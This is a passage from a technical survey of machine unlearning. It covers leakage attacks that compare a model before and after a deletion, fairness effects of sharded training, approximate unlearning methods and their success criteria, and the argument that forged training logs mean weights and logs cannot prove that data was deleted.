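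### Comparing the model before and after a deletion

Exact unlearning is a guarantee about the new model only. It gives no protection against someone who also has the old model or has saved its answers. If the two versions differ by one deleted record, a change in the answer for that record suggests it was in the original training data.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, measured how much this comparison reveals when the provider retrains from scratch. Their score is the probability that the test ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the training data, so guessing scores 0.5. For a decision tree that predicted income from census records, the comparison scored 0.882, while ordinary membership inference on the original model scored 0.497. For an image model trained on CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.881 and 0.630. The deletion had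 exposed records that were hard to detect from the original model alone. The comparison revealed little for a small network trained on MNIST, where it scored 0.511. The leak also weakened when the provider deleted many people's records at once. In one test, deleting 0.2% of the data together reduced the score from 0.972 to 0.842.

SISA also weakened the leak when Chen and colleagues tested it on one dataset, using five shards and averaging the models' probabilities. They suggest that combining the models reduces the effect of any single record. Only one of the five models changes after a deletion, so the average moves by a fifth as much as that model's prediction.

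This protection depends on keeping the constituent models private. If the provider releases them, anyone can see which one changed and compare its two versions. Each constituent model also trains on less data than a single large model would, so one record may affect it more. Chen and colleagues found that publishing only the predicted class, without probabilities, left their attack performing roughly as well as guessing. They caution that an attacker may be able to recover much of the missing information through repeated queries.

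Language models can leak the deleted text itself. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, on several collections of text. They then removed 10% of each collection and repeated the fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights, so the unlearning was exact only with respect to the fine-tuning data. The table gives the share of deleted passages that an attacker who knew the beginning of each could complete exactly:

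| Deleted text | With the retrained model | With the original model | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies, Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Synthetic patient records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The retrained model alone revealed almost nothing, but someone who had kept the original model could extract more after the deletion than before it. Wu and colleagues tried adding unrelated text during retraining, which helped only slightly, even at ten times the amount of deleted text. Adding noise to the training updates worked better, but enough noise to stop most of the extra leakage also destroyed most of what the model had gained from fine-tuning. A company can withdraw the old version if it runs the model on its own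 servers, but it can't recall published weights that people have already downloaded.

### Which groups lose accuracy

Sharding reduces accuracy most when each shard has few examples per class, so accuracy is likely to fall first on rare classes. If a class has 60 examples and the provider uses 20 shards, each constituent model trains on three on average, and about one model in 20 trains on none. In a majority vote, the models that have barely learned the class can outvote those that have learned it well.

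It is less clear whether sharding also disadvantages social groups. In *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested SISA on three datasets, used to predict income, bank deposits and reoffending by defendants. They compared predictions between groups defined by sex, race or age. Before any deletions, using between five and 20 shards had no consistent effect on fairness. SISA with five shards also had no consistent effect after random deletions of up to 20% of the data.

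They then deleted half of one group's data, for ten combinations of dataset, characteristic and group. SISA with that group's data concentrated in a few shards gave the most equal rates of favourable predictions in nine of the ten cases. This seems to contradict Bourtoule and colleagues' warning that such grouping may make predictions less fair, but equal rates of favourable predictions don't mean equally accurate predictions. A model that gave everyone the same answer would score perfectly on this measure. SISA was also less accurate than a single model on the two larger datasets. Zhang and colleagues did not establish why its predictions were more equal, and the constituent models may still learn too little about the group whose data is concentrated.

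*Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found that, even without sharding, a model's performance for a group can degrade when most of the deleted data comes from that group. A provider would therefore have to measure accuracy for each group after a large batch of deletions, since overall accuracy could hide the loss.

### Trusting the provider

Bourtoule and colleagues describe unlearning as a game between users and an "honest" service provider. The provider has to convince a user that the new model could have come from training without the user's data. The provider's evidence is the training algorithm, which guarantees this if the provider implements it correctly. They suggest that providers could publish their code, and that the authorities who enforce the right to be forgotten could inspect it. They think this would be enough because of SISA's design, although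 they recognise that users may face a provider they can't trust.

An inspector who reads the code can check that the constituent models exchange no gradients, and that a deletion restarts training from a checkpoint saved before training on the slice that contains the example. To check whether the forget set included all the copies, or what the base model trained on, the inspector also needs the data and the provider's records. The code also doesn't show that the provider ran it, since a provider could publish a correct SISA program and keep answering queries with the old constituent model.

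## Approximate unlearning and its different standards of success

A provider that did not train its model with SISA can still avoid full retraining by adjusting it. Researchers judge such approximate unlearning by several standards, and a model can meet one while failing another.

### Subtracting recorded updates

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, proposed a method called amnesiac unlearning. During training, the provider records which examples each minibatch contained and how that minibatch changed the weights. To delete an example, it subtracts every change that came from a minibatch containing it:

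$$w' = w_T-\sum_{t\in B}(w_{t+1}-w_t)$$

Here $w_T$ stands for the final weights and $B$ for the training steps whose minibatches contained part of the forget set.

The same subtraction gave 3 instead of 4 in the toy model. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that the result differs from retraining but expect the difference to be small when few minibatches are involved.

The subtraction can even move the model further from the retrained one. Suppose the toy model trains on 4, then on 8 twice. Its weight ends at 6.5. Without the 4 it would have ended at 6, so later training has already overwritten most of the first example's effect. Subtracting the original change of 2 leaves 4.5, which is three times as far from the retrained weight as 6.5 was. The toy model exaggerates the problem because each step moves it halfway to the current example, while a real network changes much less per step.

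The method also removes the contributions of other examples. With minibatches of 64 and ten epochs, deleting one example undoes ten updates, to which up to 630 other examples contributed. If the deletion affects many minibatches, the model needs some further training to recover its accuracy.

Each recorded change takes as much space as the model. For ResNet-18, at about 45 megabytes per change, ten epochs on MNIST's 60,000 training images would produce roughly 420 gigabytes of records. Graves and colleagues argue that storage usually costs less than retraining, and that a provider can limit it by recording only the changes from minibatches with data that someone might ask it to delete.

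### A Newton correction with added noise

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, developed a method for linear models, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. Let $w^*$ be the weights that minimise the total loss on all the data. To delete one example, the provider computes

$$w^-=w^*+H^{-1}g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the deleted example's share of the loss, and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. At $w^*$ the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Taking one away leaves a slope of $-g$, and the formula, a step of Newton's method, treats the remaining loss as a quadratic bowl and jumps to its lowest point.

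If the toy model trains on 4 and 8 until it converges, its weight settles at 6. The gradient for the example 4 is $6-4=2$ and the Hessian for the remaining example is 1, so the correction gives $6+2=8$, the same weight as training on 8 alone until convergence. The correction is exact here because the loss is quadratic, as it is in least-squares regression generally.

With other losses, such as that of logistic regression, a small error remains, and its direction may reveal something about the deleted example. The provider hides this error with noise, which it has to add during the original training, before any deletion request arrives. The noise is a random linear term $b^\top w$ in the loss, which shifts the minimum by a random amount. It can hide only a limited amount of error, so the provider keeps a running bound on the total error and retrains when that bound exceeds a fixed threshold.

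Guo and colleagues tested this on a million photographs of scenes, using a linear classifier on top of a network trained on public images. The classifier could handle over 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, and each deletion took 0.48 seconds instead of 124. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%.

Applying the same formula to a whole neural network is impractical. For the 11 million weights of ResNet-18, the Hessian would have about 120 trillion entries and fill 480 terabytes. Even for linear models, one Newton step may be too inaccurate. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) proves that when the number of weights grows with the number of examples, a single step requires so much noise that it damages the rest of the model. Taking a second step greatly reduces the noise required.

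### Raising the loss on the forget set

The simplest method for neural networks is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual direction of training for an example $(x,y)$ in the forget set:

$$w'=w+\beta\,\nabla_w L\big(M_w(x),y\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the step size. A method called NegGrad repeats this step many times, and some variants alternate it with ordinary training on the remaining data.

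One step with $\beta=1$ moves the converged toy model from 6 to 8, the right answer. But a second step moves it to 12 and a third to 20, because the gradient grows as the weight moves away from 4. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that gradient ascent can also make the weights and gradients grow without bound in neural networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) limits the instability by taking smaller steps on the forget set than on the remaining data.

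Theoretical results on gradient ascent are mixed. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single step succeeds for linear models and small two-layer networks under certain assumptions. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) found that ascent methods frequently fail because the forget set and the remaining data are correlated. For example, making a model worse at one cat photograph also makes it worse at other cats. They also showed that in logistic regression, alternating ascent and descent can leave the model further from the retrained model than it was at the start. The two results are compatible because the proof covers one carefully chosen step, while the failures come from longer runs.

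### Three standards of success

One standard of success is a small distance between the unlearned model's weights and those of a model retrained without the forget set. In their paper on auditability, Thudi and colleagues reject this standard because training with and without the forget set can produce the same weights.

A stricter standard compares distributions of models. With $D$ for the data that stays, $d$ for the forget set, $A$ for training and $U$ for unlearning, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning requires that, for every set $E$ of models,

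$$\Pr[U(A(D\cup d),D,d)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D)\in E]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[A(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U(A(D\cup d),D,d)\in E]+\delta$$

Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning. The inequalities resemble those of differential privacy but apply only after a deletion, so the original model may depend heavily on any example. Guo and colleagues point to the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and copies the label of the most similar one. This classifier is not differentially private, but erasing a stored example unlearns it exactly.

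The remaining standard is similar behaviour on chosen tests, such as accuracy on the forget set or resistance to membership inference. Graves and colleagues judged amnesiac unlearning this way, assuming an attacker who has the current model but no earlier version. Behavioural tests are also common in work on removing whole topics from language models. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues note in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) that methods for this generally lack formal guarantees of data removal.

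An example from Guo and colleagues shows how a model can meet one of these standards but not another. In their linear model, each training example has its own feature, and example 3 has the target value 3. Training with example 3 moves the third weight from zero towards 3, while training without it leaves the weight at exactly zero.

- If an unlearning method reduces the third weight to 0.001, the weights are very close to the retrained ones and the predictions barely differ. But retraining never produces a nonzero third weight, so anyone who reads the weights knows that example 3 was in the data. The method fails the distributional standard for any $\delta$ below 1.
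- If the provider leaves the model unchanged and tests it only on inputs that don't use the third feature, its predictions match the retrained model's perfectly. It passes this behavioural test and fails both other standards.

Adding noise during training can fix the first case. If training added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the third weight, a shift of 0.001 would change the likelihood of a typical value by only about 1%.

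A model can also meet the distributional standard but fail a test of closeness in weights, since two retrained networks may have very different weights. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the weights without changing any predictions.

Researchers also disagree about which distribution to compare with. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, compare the result with what the unlearning procedure would produce if given a retrained model and nothing to delete. Koloskova and colleagues allow comparison with any algorithm that doesn't use the forget set. This makes proofs easier, but a procedure that sets every model's parameters to zero would satisfy their definition exactly, so accuracy has to be a separate requirement.

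Unlike Bourtoule and colleagues, Suriyakumar and Wilson also count the deleted data's influence on the choice of hyperparameters. They proved that the approximate methods known in 2022 fail if the provider used the deleted data to choose hyperparameters, for example by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

### What *Unrolling SGD* measured

Anvith Thudi and Nicolas Papernot, who also worked on the auditability paper, had earlier tried to make closeness of weights a practical target in *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021). That paper defines verification error as the distance between the unlearned model's weights and those of a retrained model. Measuring it requires the retrained model, and a provider that has one no longer needs approximate unlearning, so Thudi and colleagues looked for an estimate that avoids retraining.

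They started by writing the weights after $t$ training steps in terms of the initial weights $w_0$. Let $g_i$ and $H_i$ be the gradient and Hessian for minibatch $i$, both calculated at $w_0$. Then

$$w_t\approx w_0-\eta\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}g_i+\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}f_i,\qquad f_i=-\eta H_i\Big(-\eta\sum_{j<i}g_j+\sum_{j<i}f_j\Big)$$

with $f_0=0$. The sum of gradients doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so an example's contribution to it is easy to remove. The terms $f_i$ describe how earlier examples changed the effect of later ones. In the toy model, training on 4 and then 8 gives gradients of $-4$ and $-8$ at the starting weight of 0. The sum of gradients moves the weight to 6, and $f_1=-1$ brings it back to 5.

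Their method, single-gradient unlearning, reverses only the sum of gradients. After $m$ epochs with minibatches of $b$ examples, it adds

$$\frac{\eta m}{b}\,\nabla_w L\big(M_{w_0}(x),y\big)$$

to the final weights. In the toy model this again gives 3 instead of 4, and the error of 1 is exactly the size of the neglected $f_1$. Calculating all the neglected terms for one example would take about as much work as training with minibatches of one, so Thudi, Deza and colleagues estimated their size instead. They call the estimate the unlearning error:

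$$e=\frac{\eta^2(t-1)}{2}\,\sigma\,\lVert w_t-w_0\rVert$$

where $\sigma$ is the average, over training steps, of the Hessian's largest singular value, a measure of how sharply the loss curves. The provider can calculate $e$ before anyone requests a deletion. It increases with the number of steps, the curvature and the distance that training moved the weights.

Across 160 training configurations, $e$ had a correlation of about 0.9 with the verification error on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the two are on different scales. For a language model that classified film reviews, $e$ was 85.1 when the measured distance was 4.35. This makes $e$ useful for comparing ways of training, but not for stating how close a model is to a retrained one.

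Thudi, Deza and colleagues mainly recommend training models so that they are easier to unlearn from later. Training for fewer steps reduces the error but lowers accuracy, unless the provider can start from a model trained on public data. Ordinary weight regularisation gave no consistent benefit, so they instead added a penalty on the standard deviation of the model's raw outputs, which keeps the weights closer to their starting values. For the film-review model, this reduced the verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 with almost no change in accuracy. The penalty helped less for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A moderate penalty reduced $e$ from 132 to 98 and accuracy from 77.1% to 73.2%, and the strongest reduced accuracy to 34.7%.

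These experiments tested an easier task than removing an example completely. The comparison model was trained without one minibatch in the last phase, but in most configurations it had already been trained on the full dataset in an earlier phase. A small verification error therefore shows that the method can undo one recent step, but not that it can remove every effect of the data.

*Unrolling SGD* also gives direct evidence that a provider could improve one measure of unlearning without improving another. After amnesiac unlearning, the correlation between the verification error and a membership-inference score was $-0.29$ on CIFAR-10 and $-0.02$ on CIFAR-100. Thudi, Deza and colleagues had no scale for how small the verification error must be, and concluded that this depends on the purpose of the unlearning.

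### From convex losses to neural networks

The guarantee of Guo and colleagues holds only for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one. Their regularisation makes the loss strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The loss therefore has a single minimum, and deleting a few examples can move it only slightly. Under similar assumptions, Suriyakumar and Wilson proved that deleting $m$ of $n$ examples moves the minimum by at most a constant times $m/n$, and that their correction leaves an error of order $m^2/n^2$. With 100 deletions from a million examples, $m/n$ is one in ten thousand and $m^2/n^2$ is one in a hundred million, so a little noise can hide the error.

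A neural network's loss is not convex, so removing an example could send training into a different valley. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a more cautious Newton correction that replaces the Hessian $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is large enough to make the loss convex near the current weights. But according to Koloskova and colleagues, its guarantee requires a smooth loss, a unique best model, and knowledge of the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue at that model. According to *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025), convex guarantees should extend to some other losses if the minimum stays in the same valley after the deletion and the loss is strongly convex there. Nobody had verified these conditions for transformers, the networks behind most language models.

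Koloskova and colleagues avoided assumptions about the shape of the loss altogether. Their method first scales the weights down, if necessary, to a maximum length $C_0$. It then trains on the remaining data only, limits each gradient to a maximum length $C_1$ and adds random noise at every step:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\gamma\big(\mathrm{clip}_{C_1}(g_t)+\lambda w_t\big)+\xi_{t+1}$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ controls optional regularisation and $\xi_{t+1}$ is Gaussian noise. To see why this works, imagine running the same procedure from a model that never trained on the forget set. The two starting points are at most $2C_0$ apart, and the limit on the gradients controls how much further apart each step can push them. Enough noise over enough steps makes the results hard to distinguish. Without regularisation, $T$ steps satisfy the definition if the variance of the noise is

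$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,(C_0+C_1\gamma T)^2$$

The experiments used $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ and deleted a random 10% of the data. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the noise first reduced accuracy to almost zero, but ordinary training then restored it faster than training from scratch. Reaching 40% accuracy took 10 epochs instead of 18, and 50% took 23 instead of 30. The network had only 20,000 weights, and these accuracies are low for CIFAR-10. In a CIFAR-100 experiment with a larger network whose main part had been trained on public data, the method was applied only to the last few layers, and reaching 60% accuracy took 32 epochs instead of 34.

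Koloskova and colleagues expect difficulty with much larger models. The typical length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, so at the same $\sigma$ it would be about 220 times as long for a billion weights as for 20,000. *SoK* describes other attempts to handle non-convex losses, such as updating only the most relevant weights or approximating the network with linear functions.

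In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested how well such guarantees hold in practice. They repeatedly trained a model on data that included a random half of a set of candidate batches, unlearned that half, and used the result to guess which candidates had been included. A small $\varepsilon$ limits how often such guesses can be right, so a high enough success rate rules out small values. For two methods with proofs, including one from Koloskova's earlier paper, the audit ruled out only very small values, consistent with their guarantees. For gradient ascent, Hessian-based methods and ordinary fine-tuning, it often showed that $\varepsilon$ had to exceed 50. Since $e^{50}$ is about $5\times10^{21}$, a guarantee that weak would have no practical value. The audit can refute a claimed $\varepsilon$ but can't confirm it, and it requires running the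 training and unlearning procedures many times.

### Testing outputs for independence

Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, object that an outside tester usually has no retrained model to compare with. They propose a definition that needs only the unlearned model and the original data. Flip a fair coin $Z$. For $Z=1$, draw an input from the remaining data, and for $Z=0$, draw one from the original data, including the forget set. Then give someone the model's output $\hat Y$, but not the input, and see whether they can guess the coin. A model satisfies $\varepsilon$-marginal unlearning if, for every set $E$ of possible outputs,

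$$\left|\log\frac{\Pr[Z=0\mid\hat Y\in E]}{\Pr[Z=1\mid\hat Y\in E]}\right|\le\varepsilon$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ the output is independent of the coin. A more practical version limits their mutual information, which measures how much the output reveals about the coin on average. A model that always gave the same answer would meet this limit, so Xu and Strohmer also require good performance on the remaining data.

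They proved that a model meeting both requirements has nearly the same overall distribution of outputs as a retrained model. But their bound includes a term for how differently the retrained model behaves on the remaining data and the original data, which a tester can't measure without retraining.

That term can be large enough for exact unlearning to fail the test. Suppose the remaining photographs are half cats and half dogs, while the forget set is 20% of the original data and contains only cats. An accurate retrained model will answer "cat" for 50% of the remaining photographs and 60% of the original ones. The answer is therefore evidence of how the coin landed, and $\varepsilon$ can't be below about 0.22, even though the model never trained on the forget set.

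Conversely, a model can pass without unlearning anything. If the forget set is a random sample and the output is only the predicted class, an accurate classifier will predict each class about as often for one source as for the other, whether or not it has memorized the deleted examples. Including the model's confidence in the output could reveal more, but the mutual-information version is easy to pass when the deletion is small. If the forget set is 0.1% of the original data, the output can reveal at most about 0.1% of the information in the coin flip, however the model behaves on the deleted examples.

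## The argument that weights and training logs cannot prove unlearning

In a 2021 paper, Thudi and colleagues argued that closeness of weights can't be the standard for unlearning, because different training data can produce the same weights. They extended this argument to the provider's record of its training run and concluded that a provider can prove only that it ran a particular procedure. The paper was presented at USENIX Security in August 2022, and researchers still build on it. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), for example, holds that even retraining from scratch doesn't demonstrate unlearning to an outsider.

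### One set of weights, two histories

The argument defines a model as having unlearned the forget set if training without that data could have produced its weights. But different datasets can often produce the same weights, so a model trained on the forget set may have weights that training without it could also have produced. By the definition, this model has already unlearned the data, although the provider has done nothing. Its weights are both unlearned and not unlearned, so Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can't be a property of weights.

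They compare training to building a Lego castle from bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back, and another friend has lent an identical brick that is still unused, the builder can hand over the spare and leave the castle unchanged. A builder skilled at painting could even disguise one friend's brick as another's.

A model with one weight shows how this can happen in training. It predicts $y=wx$ and has the loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, so the gradient for an example $(x,y)$ is $x(wx-y)$. At $w=0$, the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ both have a gradient of $-2$. With a learning rate of 0.05, a step on either example moves the weight from 0 to 0.1, so nobody can tell from the weight before and after the step which example the provider used.

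The gradients of $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ match only at the first step. At $w=0.1$ they are $-1.9$ and $-1.6$, so a second step on $(1,2)$ leads to 0.195 and a second step on $(2,1)$ leads to 0.18. To imitate the second step on $(1,2)$ exactly, a forger needs a new substitute, such as $(2,\,1.15)$. In general, the forger has to search again at every step. The example $(-1,-2)$ is an exception. It has the same gradient as $(1,2)$ at every weight, because reversing both signs leaves the loss unchanged.

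In a real network, a substitute has to match the gradient for every weight at once, which is much harder. But the forger can replace a whole minibatch, and then only the average gradient has to match. There are more than $10^{2200}$ ways to choose a minibatch of 1,000 from 60,000 images, so the forger has plenty of candidates.

### From weights to training logs

A provider could offer more evidence by showing how it arrived at the weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a training log designed for a different purpose, to let developers prove that they had done the work of training a model. Such proof could settle a dispute with someone who had stolen the model and claimed to own it. The log records successive checkpoints, the minibatch that led from each to the next, and settings such as the learning rate.

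To check a step, the verifier loads a checkpoint, recomputes the update with the recorded minibatch and measures the distance from the result to the next checkpoint. Different processors round numbers differently, so even a genuine step shows a small reproduction error, and the verifier accepts any distance up to some tolerance. Checking only a random selection of steps takes less computation but gives less certainty.

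Thudi and colleagues considered using such a log as a "proof of unlearning". The provider would submit a log in which no minibatch contains any of the forget set, and the verifier would recompute its steps. Thudi and colleagues found that this fails because a dishonest provider can forge a log much more easily than a thief can. The thief in Jia and colleagues' analysis may have the final weights and the training data, but has neither the log nor the random choices made during training. Working backwards from the final weights to a plausible log would take at least as much computation as training. The provider already has a genuine log and only needs to change the steps that used the forget set.

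Suppose the provider trained on 60,000 examples for ten epochs, with minibatches of 1,000. Each epoch has 60 steps, and each example appears in one of them. To hide one example, the provider has to alter only ten of the 600 steps in the log.

Thudi and colleagues describe this kind of substitution with a forging map. Let $D_1$ be the original training data and $D_2$ a dataset without the forget set. Write $B_i$ for the minibatch recorded at step $i$, and $g(w,B)$ for the weights that one training step on minibatch $B$ produces from $w$. A forging map takes every error-free log from $D_1$, keeps its checkpoints and replaces its minibatches with minibatches from $D_2$:

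$$\{(w_i,B_i)\}\;\mapsto\;\{(w_i,\tilde B_i)\},\qquad \lVert w_{i+1}-g(w_i,\tilde B_i)\rVert\le\tau\ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $\tau$ is the verifier's tolerance, and the distance on the left is the forging error. If such a map exists, $D_2$ forges $D_1$. This condition is stricter than a dishonest provider needs, because the map has to work for every log that $D_1$ could produce, while the provider has to forge only one.

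A dataset can meet this condition if it contains close copies. If moving an example by a distance $s$ changes the update by at most $Ls$, then any substitute within $\tau/L$ of the original is close enough. A dataset can also meet the condition if it is varied enough to contain a good enough match for any update.

The verifier starts each check from a recorded checkpoint, so forging errors don't build up from one step to the next. In the one-weight model, suppose the provider trained twice on $(1,2)$ and recorded the weights 0, 0.1 and 0.195, but claims to have used $(2,1)$ both times. The first step matches exactly. The second gives 0.18 instead of 0.195, a forging error of 0.015. The verifier would accept the log with a tolerance of 0.02 but reject it with a tolerance of 0.01.

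However, a forged log with small errors doesn't show that a real training run on $D_2$ could have reached the final weights. In a real run, each step starts where the last one ended, so small differences can grow, which is one reason a thief finds it hard to construct a log. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that the final weights differ by less than the gradients did at the first substitution if the losses are smooth and strongly convex, the steps are short, and the substitute continues to match closely. This result doesn't cover neural networks.

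Thudi and colleagues deal with the gap by defining a model as one that could have come from a dataset whenever a log within the tolerance exists, since nobody can reproduce even an honest run exactly. They also note that computers store weights with limited precision, so nearly equal weights can become identical. This approach is reasonable for a verifier who has to decide whether to accept a log, but it is weaker support for the original claim that training on other data can produce the same weights.

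### What the theorems prove

The proof that forging is possible relies on averaging. Suppose someone draws examples independently from a large population, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the update that a single example produces, added up over all the weights. The average over $b$ examples has a variance of $\sigma^2/b$, so large minibatches nearly always produce updates close to the population average, $\mu$. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of an exception:

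$$\Pr\big[\lVert g(w,B)-\mu\rVert\ge \tau/2\big]\;\le\; q,\qquad q=\frac{4\sigma^2}{b\tau^2}$$

If the original minibatch and a substitute both give updates within $\tau/2$ of the average, the two updates are within $\tau$ of each other. With $n$ substitutes available, the probability that all of them miss is at most $q^n$. The forger can therefore replace one step with a probability of at least $(1-q)(1-q^n)$. Theorem 2 extends this to all $\alpha$ possible logs from $D_1$, each with at most $m$ steps:

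$$\Pr[D_2\text{ forges }D_1]\;\ge\;\big((1-q)(1-q^n)\big)^{m\alpha}$$

where $q$ uses the largest variance at any checkpoint. The formula multiplies probabilities as if the steps were independent, although they reuse the same data, so its trend matters more than its exact value. As $b$ grows, $q$ approaches zero and the bound approaches one.

The bound is uninformative at ordinary sizes. With a variance of 1, a tolerance of 0.0001 and minibatches of 1,000, $q$ is 400,000, and a probability can never exceed 1. The minibatch would need more than 400 million examples to bring $q$ below 1, and about 350 billion to guarantee even odds of forging a single log of 600 steps. A small learning rate makes forging easier by shrinking the updates, but not by enough to make the bound useful. If the variance of 1 refers to the gradients and the learning rate is 0.01, $q$ is still 40.

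Covering every log is harder still, because with 60 minibatches to choose from at each of 600 steps, there are about $10^{1067}$ possible logs. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies only when minibatches are enormous. Forging may still be easy in practice with smaller ones, since the inequality gives only an upper bound on the probability of failure.

Theorem 3 takes that limit by letting the forger choose the minibatch size and collect new examples indefinitely. It assumes that each individual example has zero probability of being drawn. Then, for every tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is contained in a larger finite dataset that the forger can forge using a completely separate one. Corollary 2 concludes from this that unlearning with minibatch gradient descent is not well defined over the logs of finite datasets, and therefore not over the models either.

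Forging is possible in the limit of large minibatches, where each example matters less because it contributes only $1/b$ of the average in a minibatch of size $b$. Thudi and colleagues similarly describe a forgeable run as a very average one, which may reveal less about the particular examples it used. The theorem is therefore most secure in cases where failing to delete a person's data would probably harm them least.

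### Forging steps on MNIST

Thudi and colleagues also tried forging at realistic sizes. They trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits with a learning rate of 0.01. They picked an image to delete and a training step whose minibatch contained it. To find a substitute minibatch, they drew a pool of other images, formed random minibatches from it and computed each one's update. They kept the minibatch whose update produced weights closest to the recorded checkpoint.

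With minibatches of 1,000, the forging error was around 0.000001 in each of 100 trials with varying checkpoints and deleted images. Enlarging the pool reduced the error only slightly. Increasing the minibatch size helped much more, as the theory suggests. The error fell by several orders of magnitude as the size rose to 1,000, and more slowly after that. Swapping individual images in the best minibatch reduced the error slightly further, but the improvement levelled off after fewer than ten swaps.

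They then restricted the forger to a fixed set of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset. The error rose but stayed below 0.0001. If a verifier accepted errors of that size, a provider could use a small set of images to support a claim that it had deleted all the others. However, the experiment covered only a random sample of steps, not a complete log.

The forging error of 0.000001 is an absolute figure, so it doesn't show how closely the substitutes reproduced the deleted image's own effect on the weights, which may have been just as small. With a learning rate of 0.01 and minibatches of 1,000, one image moves the weights by 0.00001 times the length of its gradient. An image whose gradient has a length of 0.1 therefore moves them by 0.000001, as much as the forging error. Once a network classifies most digits confidently, many images will have short gradients. The forger could then keep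 the other 999 images and replace the deleted one with almost any other easy digit.

Forging doesn't always save computation either. If the forger tries $M$ substitutes at each altered step, hiding one image takes $M$ gradient calculations per epoch. An epoch of honest retraining takes 60 steps at this minibatch size, so forging takes more computation than retraining if $M$ is greater than 60. On a dataset of 60 million examples, an epoch would take 60,000 steps, and forging a single deletion would take much less computation than retraining. The computation needed for forging rises with the number of deleted examples, but a provider might still prefer to forge to keep a model that works well.

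### Whether reachable weights are also probable

Exact unlearning requires the same distribution of models as retraining, and this can fail even when forging is perfect.

Suppose the model $y=wx$ trains on the examples $(1,2)$, $(-1,-2)$ and $(1,0)$, drawing each equally often. Their average gradient is $w-\tfrac43$, so with small steps the weight settles near $\tfrac43$. The provider is then asked to delete $(1,2)$. Because $(-1,-2)$ always gives the same gradient as $(1,2)$, the provider can take any log, replace every use of $(1,2)$ with $(-1,-2)$, and have a forged log that leads to exactly the same weight. But honest retraining on the two remaining examples, again drawing each equally often, would settle near 1.

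Both datasets can produce exactly the same set of models. But for the weight to stay near $\tfrac43$ without the deleted example, the training program would have to draw the mirror image about twice as often as $(1,0)$. In 600 independent draws with equal chances, the probability of drawing the mirror image at least 400 times is less than one in a trillion. The old weight is possible without the deleted example but extremely improbable, so the example clearly influenced it.

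Thudi and colleagues have a reply to this objection, which is to change how the provider draws its data. If the forging map turns several old sequences of minibatches into the same new sequence $\tilde S$, the provider can give $\tilde S$ their combined probability:

$$\Pr{}_{\text{new}}[\tilde S]\;=\sum_{S\,\mapsto\,\tilde S}\Pr{}_{\text{old}}[S]$$

The checkpoints then have the same distribution as before, up to the forging error. In the example, the provider would draw the mirror image with probability $\tfrac23$ and $(1,0)$ with probability $\tfrac13$, and the weight would again settle near $\tfrac43$.

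This works only if the provider may choose a new sampling rule after the deletion. The usual definition of unlearning fixes the training procedure, including the rule for drawing minibatches. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) explicitly defines unlearning for a fixed dataset, forget set and randomised learning algorithm. For their audits, Sarmasarkar and colleagues use a stricter version that also fixes the initial model and the shuffling order.

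If the rule must always give each example an equal chance of being drawn, leaving the model at $\tfrac43$ fails the definition, as it should. The revised rule also brings the deleted example back indirectly, because someone who had only the two remaining examples would have no reason to draw one twice as often as the other.

Distributional definitions therefore avoid the contradiction if they fix the sampling rule. But Triantafillou and colleagues point out that measuring success then means comparing two distributions. A provider that submits one model and one log supplies only a single sample from one of them.

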